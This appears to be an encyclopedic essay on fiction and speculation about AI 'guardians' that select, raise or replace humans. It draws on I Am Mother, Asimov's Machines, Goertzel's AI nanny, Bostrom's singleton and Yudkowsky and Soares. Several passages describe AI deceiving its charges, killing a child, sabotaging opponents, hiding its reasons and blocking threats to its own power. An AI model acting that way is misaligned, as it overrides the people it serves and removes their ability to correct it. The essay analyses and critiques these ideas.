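# Selection and control of human beings by artificial agents in fiction and speculation

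## A machine that chooses, raises or replaces people

For more than a century, writers have imagined artificial agents with lasting power over human beings as a population. Such an agent, which can be called a *machine guardian*, decides who is born, how children grow up, or whether the people now alive are replaced. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a man's request to become a father is refused because he is the wrong type for the Machine that houses everyone. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems kill humanity and keep some engineered, human-like creatures instead.

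In many of these stories the machine guardian means well. It acts on some standard of what makes a good human being or a good human population. Fiction is not evidence of what real machines would do, but it provides cases detailed enough to argue over. One of the most complete is *I Am Mother*, an Australian film that Grant Sputore directed and Netflix released in June 2019.

### The plot of *I Am Mother*

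The film *I Am Mother* begins one day after an extinction event, in an underground bunker with no people in it. In the shooting script (Green, 2017), explosions are still shaking the walls when a humanoid robot switches on, takes one embryo out of cold storage and puts it into an artificial womb. A caption in the finished film gives the number of embryos in the vault as 63,000 (Travis, 2019, *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix's I Am Mother*). The robot is called only Mother, and the girl it raises is called only Daughter. Mother feeds her, folds paper animals with her and applauds her ballet. When the girl, at about six, asks why there is just one child, Mother shows her the vault and explains that mothers need time to learn.

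At sixteen, Daughter studies moral philosophy in a classroom full of empty desks. One lesson uses a version of a well-known puzzle in which five patients will die without organ transplants. A sixth arrives with a condition that is fatal but curable, and this patient's organs match all five. The doctor can treat the sixth patient and let the five die, or let the sixth die and use the organs to save the five. Mother then makes Daughter the doctor and says that only her own organs match. Daughter will not answer until she knows whether the five are good people, since a murderer among them might go on to harm others. Mother asks whether she doubts that every human being has intrinsic value, and Daughter replies that she believed it last month, when they studied Kant.

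The set reading that day is Jeremy Bentham, whose "fundamental axiom" makes the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong. Mother paraphrases this as a duty to minimise the pain of the greatest number, which is a different rule because, taken strictly, an empty world would satisfy it. Travis concludes that Mother acts on Bentham while Daughter leans towards Kant. The classroom scene does not fit this reading well, because Daughter asks which patients deserve to live and so sorts people by merit, much as Mother turns out to do. Her Kantian side appears later, when she takes a risk for a stranger she knows nothing about.

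The stranger is a wounded woman who beats on the outer door. Daughter believes that contagion has made the surface deadly, but she lets the Woman in and hides her. Mother soon finds them. The Woman says that robots identical to Mother hunt people, burn babies and starve families out of their shelters. Mother now says that human beings designed the bunker as a fail-safe to restart the species after an extinction, and that it made up the contagion so that the girl would not grow up afraid of robots in her own home. It also says that the bullet in the Woman's hip came from her own gun, and that she must therefore be lying about who shot her.

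Daughter then takes the exam her lessons have prepared her for. In the script, which differs from the film in wording and some details, the exam covers the thawing of embryos and fetal development. It also includes a true-or-false personality questionnaire, a session in which pictures and loaded words flash on a screen while a camera records her, an exercise test on a rowing machine and a mouth swab. She scores 93 per cent and passes. Her reward is to choose the next embryo, a boy.

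That night Daughter opens Mother's cabinets to compare the bullets, and they do not match. She also finds a box labelled one number below her own and sees that three places in the rack of female embryos are empty. The second child's record describes a seven-year-old girl who scored 58 per cent and is marked "failed", with "project aborted" written on the back. In the incinerator Daughter finds a child's jawbone. Earlier in the film, a caption hints at this history by dating the classroom scenes to 13,867 days after the extinction. Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* converts this to almost 38 years, about twice Daughter's age.

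The Woman holds a blade to Daughter's throat to get the door open, and the two escape. Outside they pass burnt forest, then irrigated maize and huge machines that appeared about six months before. The Woman has promised a community of survivors in some mines, but she fled the mines years ago, when the people there were going mad with hunger, and she lives alone in a shipping container. Daughter goes back for her newborn brother.

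In the bunker, Mother tells Daughter that a single mind runs every robot, inside and outside, and that this mind destroyed humanity. It says that "the failure of your species was inevitable" and that it would eventually have been alone. It wanted to make a better human, smarter and more ethical, and it takes credit for the plan, saying humans lacked the foresight to conceive of one. Daughter holds the baby in one arm and a gun in her hand while robots cut through the outer door. She asks to finish the work on her own, and hints that she will otherwise wreck it. Mother answers that she will someday, then gives in, stops the robots, and guides the barrel of the gun to its own processor. Daughter fires and that body falls, but the mind carries on in all the others. One of these follows a tracking device to the Woman's container, remarks that someone seems to have been watching out for her until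 now, and closes the doors behind it. Daughter sings to her brother and surveys the vault of embryos that are now hers to raise.

Looper interprets the Woman's arrival as part of the exam and the handover as the completion of Mother's plan, which would make Daughter's independence an illusion. It also suggests that the Woman may have been one of Mother's own early children. The dates allow this, since Travis puts her in her late thirties and the first embryo's place in the rack is empty too, but the script doesn't settle it. Two details in the script suggest that not everything went to plan. Mother drives a thumb into the Woman's wound to learn where the mines are, which makes little sense if it had been watching her for years. And before the handover, it tells Daughter that this is not what it wanted for them. Perhaps Mother made use of the Woman and then accepted a handover earlier than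 it had intended, in which case Daughter gained some independence, but less than she thinks.

### Selection, upbringing and replacement

Mother holds three powers that most stories and most real institutions keep separate. It helps to consider what each one does in the film on its own.

*Selection* is power over who comes into existence. Mother has total control of human reproduction, but at this stage of the script it seems not to care much which embryo comes next. When Daughter hesitates over the rack of male embryos, Mother tells her that there is no wrong choice. When it later calls Daughter superior to the Woman, it says this is because it raised her to be.

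In *I Am Mother*, Mother tries to raise a better human by controlling what a child learns, fears and loves. Mother chooses the books, makes up a plague, and is the child's only source of comfort for sixteen years. The film takes for granted that this works. DeFalco and Dolezal (2023), in *Raised by Robots*, point out that Daughter grows up graceful, loyal and moral, and that nothing in her body or manner shows she had a metal parent. They object that the film leaves out the role of touch in a child's development.

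*Replacement* is power over whether people stay once they exist. Mother uses it on a seven-year-old girl and on the whole species, reasoning in both cases that a failure makes room for another attempt. The record of the girl it killed reads like that of a cancelled experiment. This power also changes the character of choosing and raising people. A pupil whom a school has failed still lives in the same town, and a parent whose methods go wrong still has the child, but Mother can start again with the next embryo.

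### The standard, its author and its critics

Three questions apply to any machine guardian: what standard it applies, who set that standard, and who can contest it. The answers introduce the basic terms of the subject.

The *criterion* is the standard by which the agent counts a human, or a human population, as a success. Mother's criterion is a smarter and more ethical human being. Nobody can observe these qualities directly in a child, so Mother uses the exam score as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what it wants. The fit is loose because the exam checks technical knowledge, temperament, reactions to pictures and physical fitness, but never requires Daughter to do right by somebody at a cost to herself. She does that when she shelters the Woman, but her score of 93 per cent does not measure it. The score of 58 per cent is an even poorer guide, since it belongs to a child of seven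 whose character was still forming. Mother says that the exam tests its own competence more than Daughter's, which, if true, means the second child died because of Mother's mistakes.

A proxy that decides who stays also creates *selection pressure*, a push on a population's traits that arises when some kinds of people are created, kept or multiplied more than others. Suppose Mother raised fifty cautious children and fifty bold ones, and nine in ten of the cautious passed the exam but only six in ten of the bold. Of the 75 children who passed, 45, or 60 per cent, would be cautious, although nobody had set out to prefer caution. If the survivors had children who took after them, the same exam would raise the share to about 69 per cent in the next generation. In the film, each new child comes from the same frozen stock, so a failure or two hardly alters the mix. Instead, Mother's method changes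 from one child to the next, so the exam has so far been selecting among ways of raising children.

Mother gives two answers about who set the criterion. It first describes a facility that humans designed and a "primary directive" to care for humanity. Later it describes the plan as its own. Both answers may be true, if people wrote the directive and Mother worked out what it required. "Care for humanity" could refer to the people who are alive, to the species, or to what the species might be at its best. Under the last reading, Mother could kill nearly everyone and still regard itself as obedient. The film's editor, Sean Lahiff, told Francisco in *'I Am Mother' Editor Explains Ending* that Mother's intentions were for the good of humankind "as she saw it". The people it killed would certainly have rejected that view of their good. Whether this makes Mother misaligned depends on whether *alignment*,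 the effort to make an AI system pursue what humans want or value, should track the words of an instruction, the wishes of whoever gave it, or the interests of everyone it affects. People who work on alignment disagree about this.

Hardly anyone can contest the criterion. The second child could not appeal, and the Woman has a gun but is still locked in a room. Daughter calls the exam a stupid test but takes it anyway. She wins her only concession after she has passed, when she is armed and standing among the embryos, and so has power over the two things Mother values most, the embryos and Daughter herself. Nobody Mother had judged unfit ever had that leverage.

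Some of what Mother does to Daughter is *paternalism*, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. The invented plague and the locked airlock are examples. The Spool's *I Am Mother Review* observes that Mother and the Woman both want Daughter to accept that they know what is best for her, and the Woman also lies to get her way. Mother is sometimes careful about consent. It leaves the Woman a syringe of penicillin and says that it cannot force her to take it, and when the Woman refuses an anaesthetic, Daughter operates without one. But Mother did not kill the second child for that girl's own good, so the usual defences of paternalism, which appeal to what parents and doctors may do for those in their care, do not apply. Any defence would have to claim that one person may be killed to improve others.

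### What sets a guardian apart

Wright and Nelson, in *I Am Mother*, an episode of their film podcast, distinguish Mother, which killed almost everybody, from the machines of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* because it sincerely wants what is best for humanity, and they find it more disturbing for that reason. The distinction makes no difference to the dead, but it changes how one can argue against the machine. An AI that simply exterminates people, like the imaginary paperclip maximiser that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, acts on a criterion that leaves people out. The objection that human lives have value is enough against such a machine, but Mother already accepts it and has built farms to feed the next generation. Mother both saves humanity and hastens its end, which Sputore presented as alternatives for robots at the film's premiere, as quoted in The Duke Chronicle's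 *Sundance 2019* (2019).

The scenario also differs from eugenics, the attempt to improve a human population by controlling who has children. In Lancaster University's *Science Fiction and the Ethics of Artificial Wombs*, a discussion of her book on the subject, Evie Kendal notes that Aldous Huxley wrote *Brave New World*, the most famous novel about artificial wombs, when eugenics was mainstream. Human officials run the hatcheries in Huxley's novel. Human eugenicists belong to the population they try to improve, and they need doctors, clerks and judges who may refuse to help. They also grow old and lose office. Mother needs no helpers, because it runs all the bodies, and no successor will replace it. The contrast weakens where people control the machine and use it to hide their own role.

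Other writers have given machines different combinations of these powers. Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov wrote about machines that take charge of adults. Ira Levin, the manga artist Keiko Takemiya and Orson Scott Card each put a whole society under a computer's control. Aaron Guzikowski's television series *Raised by Wolves*, in which androids raise children from embryos on another planet, comes closest to *I Am Mother*. In the table, "upbringing" covers steering adults as well as raising children.

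| Work | Power the agent holds | Its criterion | Who set the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Selection: very strong infants die, and some adults may not have children | People who suit life inside the Machine | Human builders long ago; a Committee applies it |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Upbringing: robots run adults' lives and operate on the brains of the unhappy | Safety from harm | The robots' inventor |
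| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Upbringing, faintly: Machines that run the economy ease their opponents out of influence | No harm to humanity as a whole | Human designers, in a law that the Machines extend |
| Levin, *This Perfect Day* (1970) | Selection and upbringing: a computer decides who has children and keeps everyone on drugs | Docility and sameness | A hidden group of human programmers |
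| Takemiya, *Toward the Terra* (1977–80) | All three: computers control birth and fostering, and weed out telepaths at a test in adolescence | Obedient people without psychic powers | The human founders of computer rule |
| Card, *The Memory of Earth* (1992) | Upbringing: an orbiting computer turns minds away from dangerous inventions | People who cannot destroy their planet | The planet's first settlers |
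| Guzikowski, *Raised by Wolves* (2020–22) | Upbringing; later another android plans to turn the colonists into sea creatures | A peaceful colony without religion | The androids' human creator |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Replacement: AI systems kill humanity and keep human-like creatures | Creatures that approve of everything the AI does | Nobody by design; the drives are a by-product of training |

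Mother is more ambitious than the other guardians, which mostly want people who are safe, quiet or agreeable. Mother wants them to be good, which is harder to specify and harder to object to. Human beings wrote at least the first version of the criterion in every row except the last. In Levin's novel, those people are still in charge and use the computer as cover. Elsewhere, things tend to go wrong because the machine reads its instruction more broadly than the people who wrote it did, or because nobody is left who can amend it. This pattern does not show how often such guardians would fail, because stories favor the ones that go wrong.

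Four positions on the machine guardian have serious defenders. Some hold that such an agent could be justified because people left to themselves may well destroy each other, and a guardian might prevent this. Others argue that the machine would select for the wrong thing, since any score it could use would drift away from goodness once lives depended on it. A third group objects that the power itself would be wrong, however well the machine chose. A fourth holds that replacing people with better humans or artificial minds may be acceptable, in part because more people may flourish afterwards than died. The defenders disagree about whether anyone can measure human goodness well enough to select for it, and whether a machine could raise a child well. They also disagree about whether approval from the people it raised, such as Daughter's partial approval, is worth anything, and whether a good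 result can justify a power that nobody is able to remove. Finally, they disagree about how much people who do not yet exist matter compared with the people who would be replaced.

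## The case for a machine guardian

People who defend a machine guardian usually begin with what would happen if nobody steered humanity's future. The most careful argument of this kind is in Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), though it concerns control over evolution in general, and a machine is only one possible controller. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thinks that ordinary competition could eliminate everything people care about without any war or disaster, and that in that case only a single power coordinating the whole world could prevent it.

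### Where competition might lead

Bostrom rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably go on producing good things because it has produced minds, language and reason. He argues that the past record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, every observer would still live on one of the others and see an unbroken run of success in its past. Even if intelligence was almost certain to evolve, the traits that evolution favoured in the past may not be the ones it favours in the future.

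Suppose that people learn to make *uploads*, working copies of human minds that run on computers. Uploads that want to get ahead begin to hire specialist software for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for deciding how to live. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to those that hire software. Eventually there may be a rich economy with no conscious beings in it, which Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive labour, because humour, love, art and play no longer give an economic advantage. Bostrom calls beings that keep both consciousness and such interests *eudaemonic agents*. He would consider the outcome a disaster even if their numbers did not fall, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

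This sounds far-fetched partly because present conditions are so different, but Bostrom thinks they are temporary. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved to want sex and children rather than the largest possible number of descendants. Pregnancy and childhood also take a long time, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Copying minds would remove both limits on population growth. A population of uploads that doubled every month would be about four thousand times larger after a year. Even if people colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Incomes would fall towards subsistence, and the agents that wasted least on themselves would outlast the rest.

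Bostrom doubts that dancing and joking would survive as signals in the way that a peacock's tail survives because only a fit bird can support one. Many such displays serve sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also guarantee its quality with fewer resources than any display would take. Some such signals also have no value in themselves. He gives the example of the Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest, who competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

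### From prevention to a singleton

Even if one of these futures is the default, Bostrom argues against accepting it on the grounds that the fitter type deserves to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, he points out, and nobody would call that a good result.

Bostrom treats the prevention of dangerous variants as only a supporting measure, for instance through laws against building powerful AI with hostile goals. Error-correcting codes could make the copying of uploads almost perfect, and doctors could scan embryos for unwanted mutations. But new kinds of agent also come from learning, growing up, new ideas and combining mental parts in untried ways. To rule all of that out, a society would have to ban personal experiment and any social reorganisation, and Bostrom rejects the resulting "fossilized world" as undesirable in itself. The ban would also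 come too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. They would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen. Mother's way of restarting the species in *I Am Mother* is close to this policy, and it is practical for a mind with an army of robots but plainly unethical.

The other option is to change which traits succeed. Biologists call the link between an agent's traits and its rate of reproduction the *fitness function*, and laws and customs already set part of it. Bostrom would tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, but would otherwise leave useful outsourcers alone unless they threatened to take over. Suppose outsourcers grow by 3 per cent a year and eudaemonic agents by 2 per cent. Outsourcers who start as 1 per cent of the population will then make up half of it after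 about 470 years. A tax and subsidy that closed this gap in growth would keep the shares constant without anyone deciding which individuals exist, and outsourcers would still do the work they do best.

A free market would probably not preserve eudaemonic agents on its own. Powerful outsourcers might steal from eudaemonic agents or bend the law in their own favour. Values might also drift in only one direction over the generations. And a far future that still contains eudaemonic agents is a public good, which everyone may want but nobody has a reason to pay for.

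A single country could not do it either, at least not for long. With the same figures, a country that gave up one point of growth to protect its eudaemonic citizens would, after 500 years, be about 130 times smaller than a rival that started at the same size and gave up nothing. Its government might foresee this and drop the policy early. Selection would then operate between countries instead of between individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. With no competitors, it could forgo growth without being overtaken. It could also avoid the fossilized world by allowing novelty and stepping in later if an experiment went wrong.

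Bostrom does not predict any of this. He sees no strong reason to think that the dystopian path is the default, or that it is not. Even if it were, he treats which policies to promote now as a separate question, because a singleton might become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall to an invader or copy a better neighbour, but a singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance and mind control might keep it in power. Bostrom nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

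This argument is a weak case for a machine in particular because the word "singleton" covers so much. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance of great powers and a moral code that enough people enforce on each other. Almost any arrangement that coordinated the whole world would qualify. The claim that only a singleton could do the job is therefore fairly safe, but it is no reason to prefer a superintelligent machine to a treaty. To prefer the machine, one needs a reason to think that human institutions would be too slow, too weak or too easily corrupted. Bostrom does mention one attraction of a machine, which is that it could enforce only a few background conditions and the people living under it would hardly notice it.

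### "The Evitable Conflict"

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy so well that war and unemployment have nearly vanished. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, is worried by small errors, such as a steel company making too much steel and a canal in Mexico falling behind schedule. He suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin.

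Calvin sees that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being or let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this rule to humanity, and they reason that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. They have therefore arranged just enough trouble to make a few of their opponents lose their positions. Nobody dies, and the losses are small. When Byerley asks for an explanation, the Machines decline to give one, and Calvin thinks this is because the truth would hurt people.

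Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that they did not understand. This is a serious argument, because if the only alternative to a guardian is to remain at the mercy of such forces, people who accept one give up less than they suppose. Bostrom's scenarios are examples of how badly that alternative could go. But unlike a drought, the Machines reduce the influence of the people who would reopen the question of whether to have them, so if the Machines were mistaken about humanity's good, fewer people would be in a position to correct them. Calvin cannot say what that good is. She supposes that it might be a farming society or a wholly urban one, and that only the Machines know. She trusts them because of how they were built and because the economy runs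 well. A further objection, from the theory of domination, is that such a power may wrong people even when it is right.

### A guardian that leaves

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian with explicit limits and a fixed term. His essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its job would be to delay the *Singularity*, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it go well. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its job.

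In Goertzel's proposal, the nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly making itself much more intelligent, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misread its instructions, and give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary.

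He rests the proposal on five premises. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and human beings become less able to watch for the danger. A nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could be relied on to launch a good Singularity. And a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable, so the nanny must be temporary. The premise about monitoring gives a reason, missing from Bostrom's argument, to put a machine in charge instead of a committee.

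Goertzel compares the nanny to government, which he dislikes but thinks necessary. People did without government in the Stone Age, when they were few and their weapons were poor. He concedes that installing a nanny would need either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one party acting unilaterally. He answers the worry that absolute power corrupts by saying that this is a fact about human psychology. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems in general would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this holds for a machine competing with its equals, and the nanny would have none. But he also specifies that the nanny should block any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, so the drive he attributes to competition is already built in.

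Other details are also less reassuring than they first appear. The nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than return it to human beings. In Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal article on the same idea, the delay might even be permanent. The nanny would also be barred from doing what a strong majority would oppose if they knew, but it would have to estimate this itself. The rule might well have stopped Asimov's Machines from demoting people for their opinions, but it would not protect a minority whose mistreatment most people were willing to accept.

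Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, made the main technical objection, summarised in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that building a safe nanny would first require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that the nanny would be the harder of the two to build. He reasoned that a machine that rewrites itself must keep its goals intact through every change, whereas the nanny would hardly rewrite itself. He seems right that this removes one hard problem, but someone must still specify the goals, and Goertzel admits there is no perfect way to do so. He adds that the nanny might misread even the instruction to consider that it was misreading its instructions, but he argues that the alternatives are worse.

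### Choosing the best child

Bostrom's singleton changes how fast different types of agent multiply, and Goertzel's nanny mostly polices technology, but neither chooses which child will be born. The philosophical support for that choice comes from reproductive ethics. In 2001, Julian Savulescu proposed the *principle of procreative beneficence*, under which people having a child should select, of the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, or a life at least as good as the others'.

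The argument begins with a couple who have two embryos from fertility treatment. A test shows that one would grow into a child with a severe genetic disease, and nearly everyone thinks the couple has reason to choose the other. Yet this choice would not spare any child a harm, because the two embryos would become different people. The *non-identity problem* is the difficulty of explaining how a choice can wrong somebody who would not have existed without it. Savulescu answers that a world containing the better life is better, even if nobody in particular gains. If that is the reason to avoid disease, it applies equally to any other gene that affects how well a life goes. In *Bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues for engineering babies*, he told Motherboard that a couple with ten embryos ought to test them all and favour the ones with genes linked to a better life as well as those least disposed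 to disease.

Savulescu and Guy Kahane later restated the principle as a "significant moral reason" in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009). They base the choice on the well-being a child can expect and give no special standing to being normal. Clinics can now rank embryos by *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genes. Supporters of this screening often appeal to procreative beneficence, according to a review of the debate, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. After the birth of Aurea Smigrodzki, the first baby whose parents chose her embryo by a polygenic score for future health, Savulescu argued for pursuing the technology in *The moral case for eugenics*.

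Robert Sparrow has been one of the principle's most persistent critics. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), he accuses Savulescu of sliding from the trivially true claim that parents have some reason to choose the best child to the claim that they do wrong if they choose another. He points out that good parents do not spend all their spare money on their children's education, or teach them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. If parents do not owe this much to an existing child, it is hard to see why they would owe it when choosing between embryos. Savulescu and Kahane, in *Understanding procreative beneficence*, reply that the duty was never absolute and has about the same force as the advice to give your child the best education. This answers the charge that the principle demands too much, but it also makes the principle much less striking.

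A harder question is what "best" means. Savulescu thinks the main theories of well-being all favour a familiar list of traits, but Sparrow finds problems with each theory. If a good life is a pleasant one, parents should look for high levels of serotonin. If it is one in which people get what they want, parents should choose children with little ambition or curiosity. If it contains objective goods such as love, wisdom and beauty, there may be no common scale for ranking different mixtures of them. Counting the options open to a child does not help much, since the same child cannot have the build of both a champion jockey and a basketball star. Savulescu and Kahane accept that the two best objections to their view are that it needs some account of well-being and that it relies on reasons to make the world better when no particular person benefits.

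Sparrow also argues that the principle would lead every parent to want the same child, and perhaps the same embryo, because "best" leaves no room for variety. This is hard to reconcile with the previous objection. If no scale ranks the goods of life, many embryos are no worse than any other, and the principle allows parents to choose any of them. Parents would all want the same child only if some fairly complete ranking existed. The danger therefore arises when people act as though they have such a ranking but do not.

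The principle also seems to imply that parents should have light-skinned sons where racism or contempt for women makes other lives harder. Savulescu responds that a surplus of boys would correct itself as wives became scarce, and that social reform is the right remedy for injustice. Sparrow answers that no similar correction would protect a racial minority, which might meet more hostility as it shrank. In *The best possible child* (2007), Michael Parker agrees that parents have important obligations concerning the foreseeable lives of their future children, but denies that a duty to have the best child adequately describes them. His view fits a weaker rule, that parents should have a child whose life is likely to go well enough.

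### When the selector is not a parent

A machine guardian has no children of its own, so any duty it has to bring about children with better lives must come from something other than parenthood. In *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), Sparrow observes that for a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, duties follow from the power to change outcomes, and parents have no special role. On this view, anyone who can get other people to have children with better lives should do so, by campaigning, by offering incentives and sometimes by coercion. Sparrow means this as a warning about where Savulescu's reasoning leads, but a defender of the guardian can accept it, since a machine that controlled all reproduction would have more power over which children exist than any parent has had.

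The duty would not transfer so easily if it came from the parents' own wish for their child to flourish, which is how Sparrow reads some of Savulescu's 2001 paper. An agent without that wish would not have the same reason to choose well. Parents also have a personal stake in the result because, as Sparrow's *Human enhancement for whom* describes, their lives become bound up with their children's. A guardian would need something in its design to serve the same purpose.

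Savulescu does not want the state to enforce the principle. He holds that parents should be free to choose badly, and he defends even their right to select a child with a disability. This freedom protects people's interest in their own reproduction. A guardian has no such interest, so the freedom does not protect its choices, and a guardian that overrode parents would violate it. Sparrow doubts that the freedom is secure even for parents, because their choices can harm others. If a gene gave partial resistance to an infectious disease, parents who declined it would put their neighbours' children at risk. Savulescu could answer that reproductive freedom nearly always outweighs such harms, which is plausible for most traits that people can now select but less so for Sparrow's example of disease resistance.

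The guardian would also be choosing for a whole population. Petersen, in *On the partiality of procreative beneficence*, argues that supporters of the principle have not justified giving the reproducers' own child more weight than everyone else. Without that partiality, the selector should pick the child who would do the most good overall, even if another child would have a better life. Many ethicists regard this as the old eugenic mistake. *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children* notes that choosing children to strengthen society invites the criticisms that discredited the eugenic programmes of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

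A machine guardian that also controlled upbringing would have one advantage over parents. A couple in a racist society has to take the racism as given, but the machine could remove the prejudice, which is the remedy Savulescu prefers, without selecting children by skin color. However, a single guardian would repeat its mistakes in every child, while a million couples would make different ones. Procreative beneficence also does not justify Mother's worst act, killing a seven-year-old girl so that a better one can take her place. Savulescu and Kahane's principle compares possible children once someone has decided to have a child, and it gives no one a reason to kill an existing one.

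Orson Scott Card's novel *The Memory of Earth* (1992) shows a guardian that selects for a purpose of its own. The first settlers of the planet Harmony, whose ancestors had ruined Earth by war, put a computer called the Oversoul in orbit and altered their own genes so that it could reach their descendants' minds. When someone starts to work out a weapon or vehicle that would let armies strike from far away, the Oversoul makes the thought slip away. Forty million years later, people still live on Harmony and fight only small wars. This is about as good a record as a defender of machine guardians could want, and the settlers chose the restraint, though their descendants did not.

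But the Oversoul is wearing out, and dangerous ideas have begun to get through. It needs people who can hear it well enough to take part in a journey back to Earth, and over generations it has brought together couples whose children would be sensitive to it. This breeding has a different criterion from the one the settlers had in mind. It can't be defended as giving those children the best lives, but it might still be right if the whole planet depends on it. The boy Nafai, one of those who hear the Oversoul most clearly, finds his enemy Gaballufix lying drunk in the street, and the Oversoul urges him to kill the man to get an object that the journey requires. It cannot force him, but it has spent generations producing people who would listen to it, and Nafai resists and then obeys.

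### What a defender has to assume

This case depends on the guardian's criterion being sound. Bostrom's tax, which favours conscious beings with some capacity for love and play, needs only a rough idea of what is worth keeping, whereas Savulescu's proposal to pick the best embryo requires ranking whole lives. The tax could also get many details wrong without doing much damage. A cautious defender would therefore have the guardian protect a minimum and leave the rest to the people under its protection. The guardian would still need some test of who met the minimum, and agents would gain by passing it whether or not they had the qualities it was meant to detect.

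The defender also has to believe that the agent will stay as it was built, for 200 years in Goertzel's plan and indefinitely in Bostrom's. But a guardian that nobody can corrupt may also be impossible to correct. Goertzel tries to solve this by making the nanny resist changes to its goals while staying open to criticism of how it interprets them, though the nanny would decide which criticisms were good. Card's settlers seem to have had the opposite problem, since their computer kept its purpose while its machinery failed.

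Finally, there must be no better alternative. Bostrom's list contains several candidates, including the world republic and the alliance of powers. Goertzel rejects some others. He thinks that giving up only the most dangerous technologies, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested, would need a nanny to enforce it, and that a country which stopped its research alone would give its rivals an advantage. These worries are reasonable, but a machine is the best choice only if the timing is also right. The danger must come too soon for human institutions to adapt, yet late enough for somebody to build a guardian and find out whether it is safe. Goertzel wanted people to see how the nanny behaved before they gave it much power, and such a trial would use up some of the time left before the danger arrived.

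## The case that the machine would select for the wrong thing

The trial run that Goertzel wanted could miss an important kind of failure. A weak guardian may look after existing people well only because it has no better way of getting what it values. Once it controlled medicine, reproduction and industry, it could produce people who fit its criterion better, or something other than people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nearly any criterion would then be the wrong one. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. An essay in the book's online supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, addresses the hope that such an AI might keep people because it liked something about them.

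### The symmetry argument

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love human beings because they are good at simplifying things. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people would be safe because they produce truths and arouse curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that words like "truth" and "beauty" make this reasoning look better than it is, so they test it with a more neutral word by supposing that AI companies had produced a superhuman AI that cared about symmetry.

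An AI that loved symmetry could still harm people, even though they are roughly symmetrical, left to right, and make large numbers of symmetrical car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something far more symmetrical, and it could build factories that made wheels more efficiently than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the mistake of thinking such an AI would never harm people to the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods as a source of power, although there are much better ways to generate electricity.

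They then suppose, as a very unlikely concession to the optimist, that the AI's idea of symmetry is so peculiar that human beings score well on it. Even so, the people now alive are not the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical living person repeatedly or to engineer improved humans. Letting these people move about freely would not be the most efficient way to keep them, so it would probably store them on something like farms and use the resources it saved to make more. This would last only until it found something that met the criterion better than humans.

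Suppose the average person scores 70 on the AI's scale and the best person alive scores 90. Eight billion average people are worth 560 billion points, and eight billion clones of the best person are worth 720 billion. If a clone needs half the resources of an average person, the AI can keep sixteen billion of them, worth 1,440 billion. Now suppose a metal ornament scores only 10 but needs a thousandth of the resources of a clone. The AI could then get over a hundred times more points by using the same resources for ornaments, without having become hostile to anyone at any stage.

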